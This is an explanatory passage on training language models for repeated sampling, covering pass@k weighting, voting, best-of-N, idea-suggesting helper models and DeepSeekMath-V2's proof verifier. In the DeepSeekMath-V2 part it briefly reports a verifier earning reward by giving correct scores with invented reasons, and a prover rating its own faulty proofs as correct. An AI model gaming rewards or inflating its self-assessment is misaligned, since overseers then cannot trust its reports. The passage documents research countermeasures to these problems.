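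This calculation assumes that every problem has p = 0.6 after training. If training has instead raised p to 1 on 60% of the problems and lowered it to 0 on the rest, average accuracy on one attempt is still 60%, but extra attempts help only when the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer. Selection then succeeds at most 60% of the time, less than the 69% possible without training. Real losses of coverage are much smaller, but they reduce the benefit of sampling in the same way.

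In NVIDIA's experiment, going from one attempt to 200 added more points after training (170) than before it (142). In most of that training, the model learned to imitate another model's solutions, which may have taught it new approaches as well as making it use existing ones more often.

### Training for success within k attempts

If a developer knows that users will draw k answers and check them, training can aim directly at pass@k. Each problem's gradient then has the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1), the rate at which pass@k rises with p. For k = 8, the weights are:

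| Success rate p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 |

Training for pass@1 gives every problem a weight of 1. Training for pass@8 gives a weight above 1 to problems with p below about 0.26, and almost no weight to problems the model usually solves.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, showed how to estimate this gradient from a group of n answers. Every correct answer gets a reward of k/n. A wrong answer gets k/n times the probability that k − 1 answers drawn from the rest of the group include a correct one. Wrong answers thus get some reward for belonging to a set that includes a correct answer, so the model loses less reward when it tries unusual approaches that fail.

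When training for pass@4 with eight answers per group (n = 8, k = 4), if only one answer is correct, it gets a reward of 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.21. The difference is 0.29, compared with 0.125 when training for pass@1. If five of the eight answers are correct, any four must include a correct one, so all eight get 0.5 and the group provides no signal. A group with no correct answers provides none either.

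In their experiments on MATH, training for pass@8 lowered accuracy on one attempt and raised it on many:

| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.24 | 37.08 | 42.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.69 | 42.62 | 48.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.15 | 55.41 | 56.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.63 | 59.04 | 61.88 |

Walder and Karkhanis report that lowering k during training can improve both measures. A large k first encourages exploration, and a smaller k then makes the successes more reliable.

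The gains in pass@k are calculated as if the check were perfect, but the training concentrates on hard problems, where an imperfect check is least reliable. Suppose the training raises p on a problem from 0.01 to 0.02. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct rises by 8.7 percentage points. With the verifier from the earlier example, the chance of submitting a correct answer rises by only 5.3 points, because most of the answers that pass are still wrong.

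### Why accuracy on one attempt can fall

Training a model for either pass@1 or pass@k can harm the other, even though raising p, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, improves both on any one problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that the conflict arises between problems, because they all share the model's weights and an update that helps with one can hurt another.

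For example, suppose the success rate p is 0.05 on half the problems and 0.9 on the other half. An update raises the success rate on the hard problems to 0.06 and lowers it on the easy ones to 0.88. Average pass@1 falls by half a percentage point, but average pass@8 rises by 2.7 points because eight attempts still solve nearly all the easy problems. Training for pass@1 and training for pass@8 would therefore push the model in opposite directions.

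Barakat and colleagues looked for such conflicts in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Of the 550 MATH problems they used, 86 were hard for the model and 464 were easy. Updates that helped with the hard problems tended to reduce average accuracy, and under the pass@k weights these 86 problems outweighed the other 464. The sample left out problems of medium difficulty, which probably made the conflict look stronger than it would on the full set.

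On average over five separate runs, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8 raised its pass@8 on MATH-500 from 83.8% to 85.5% but lowered its pass@1 from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients for pass@1 and pass@8 pointed in slightly similar directions at the start of training and in increasingly opposed directions later. The loss of 2.4 points on single attempts is large for a gain of 1.65 points that users get only if they draw eight answers and recognise the right one.

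### Training for a vote or a scorer

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, apply the same idea to other selection methods. They work out how much a small change in p would alter the final result and weight the training accordingly. For majority voting, they assume that the correct answer wins if it gets at least m of N votes. The weight in reinforcement learning is then

N × C(N − 1, m − 1) × p^(m−1) × (1 − p)^(N−m)

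which is largest when p = (m − 1)/(N − 1). With 16 votes and five needed to win, the peak is at p = 0.27. Training concentrates on problems where the vote is close and spends little effort on those the correct answer already wins easily or has almost no chance of winning.

Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by a weight that depends on the answer's rank. If a share u of the model's answers score lower, the weight is N × u^(N−1). With N = 8, an answer that scores higher than 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, and a median answer has a weight of 0.06.

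Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the method on MATH with Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning it for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. The model learned to give answers without written solutions, so part of the gain in pass@64 may come from guessing more numbers. This is less of a concern in their voting experiment, which included written solutions. Fine-tuning for a vote over 16 answers raised the vote's accuracy from 23.6% to 25.9% without lowering accuracy on one attempt, but that gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of either score.

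A model trained with reinforcement learning for use with 16 attempts per problem solved 40.0% of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 35.8% after ordinary training. All these models were weak by current standards, and the method has yet to produce similar gains on a strong reasoning model.

### Training a small model to guide a large one

Another way to make repeated attempts more useful is to give them different starting ideas. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests up to ten ideas for solving a problem, such as a theorem to use or a way to split the problem into cases. A 32-billion-parameter model then divides its attempts among the ideas. Only the smaller model is trained, and its reward is the success rate of the larger model's attempts with the most useful idea.

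The test set consisted of 1,000 problems that the large model had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. The table shows how many of them it solved in 128 new attempts.

| Source of the ideas | Solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Trained small model, but ideas for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Untrained small model | 28.9% |
| Untrained large model | 33.8% |
| Trained small model | 39.2% |

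Ideas for the wrong problem helped a little, probably because any change to the prompt makes the attempts more varied, but most of the improvement required ideas that suited the problem. The trained small model's ideas also helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been used in training the small model. Llama solved 34.3% of the same problems with these ideas and 26.2% without them.

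Labiad and colleagues first repeated an earlier experiment and found that the benefit of suggesting ideas disappeared once ordinary sampling used a higher temperature and restricted unlikely tokens less. They used those settings for all the comparisons in the table, so the improvement does not come from a weak baseline.

Suggesting the ideas adds less than 0.3% to the computation for 128 attempts. But training takes a lot of computation because the large model has to write 1,024 answers to each training problem. Writing and grading them took about 94% of the training time. The method is also useful only with a good way to check answers, because even with the best ideas, a single attempt succeeded 2.2% of the time, too rarely for voting to usually pick a correct answer.

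### Models trained to check their own work

Many mathematical proofs have no final number to check against an answer key, so both training and selection need a judge that can assess the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write proofs and to find faults in them.

Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors and 0 for fundamentally wrong. The model learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. But it could earn the full reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults described in an analysis were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses,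 as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were no less accurate.

The proof writer then had to assess its own proof in the same format. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the meta-verifier fully approves the reasons given, the rewards are:

| Proof's score | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
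| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The training rewards the model more for reporting an error in its proof than for not reporting it, and still more for correcting it. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the reported faults. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the check confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

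On the hardest problems, the finished model also used selection on a large scale:

1. It wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times.
2. The software kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported faults.
3. The model wrote a corrected proof for each pair, up to 512 in total.
4. The process continued for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 checks.

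Human experts then graded the best proofs. In late 2025, the system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the highest human score was 90.

The same model does all 64 checks and may miss the same fault every time, so the checks are not independent. In these contests, however, the experts confirmed that every proof that passed all 64 was correct. For the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.
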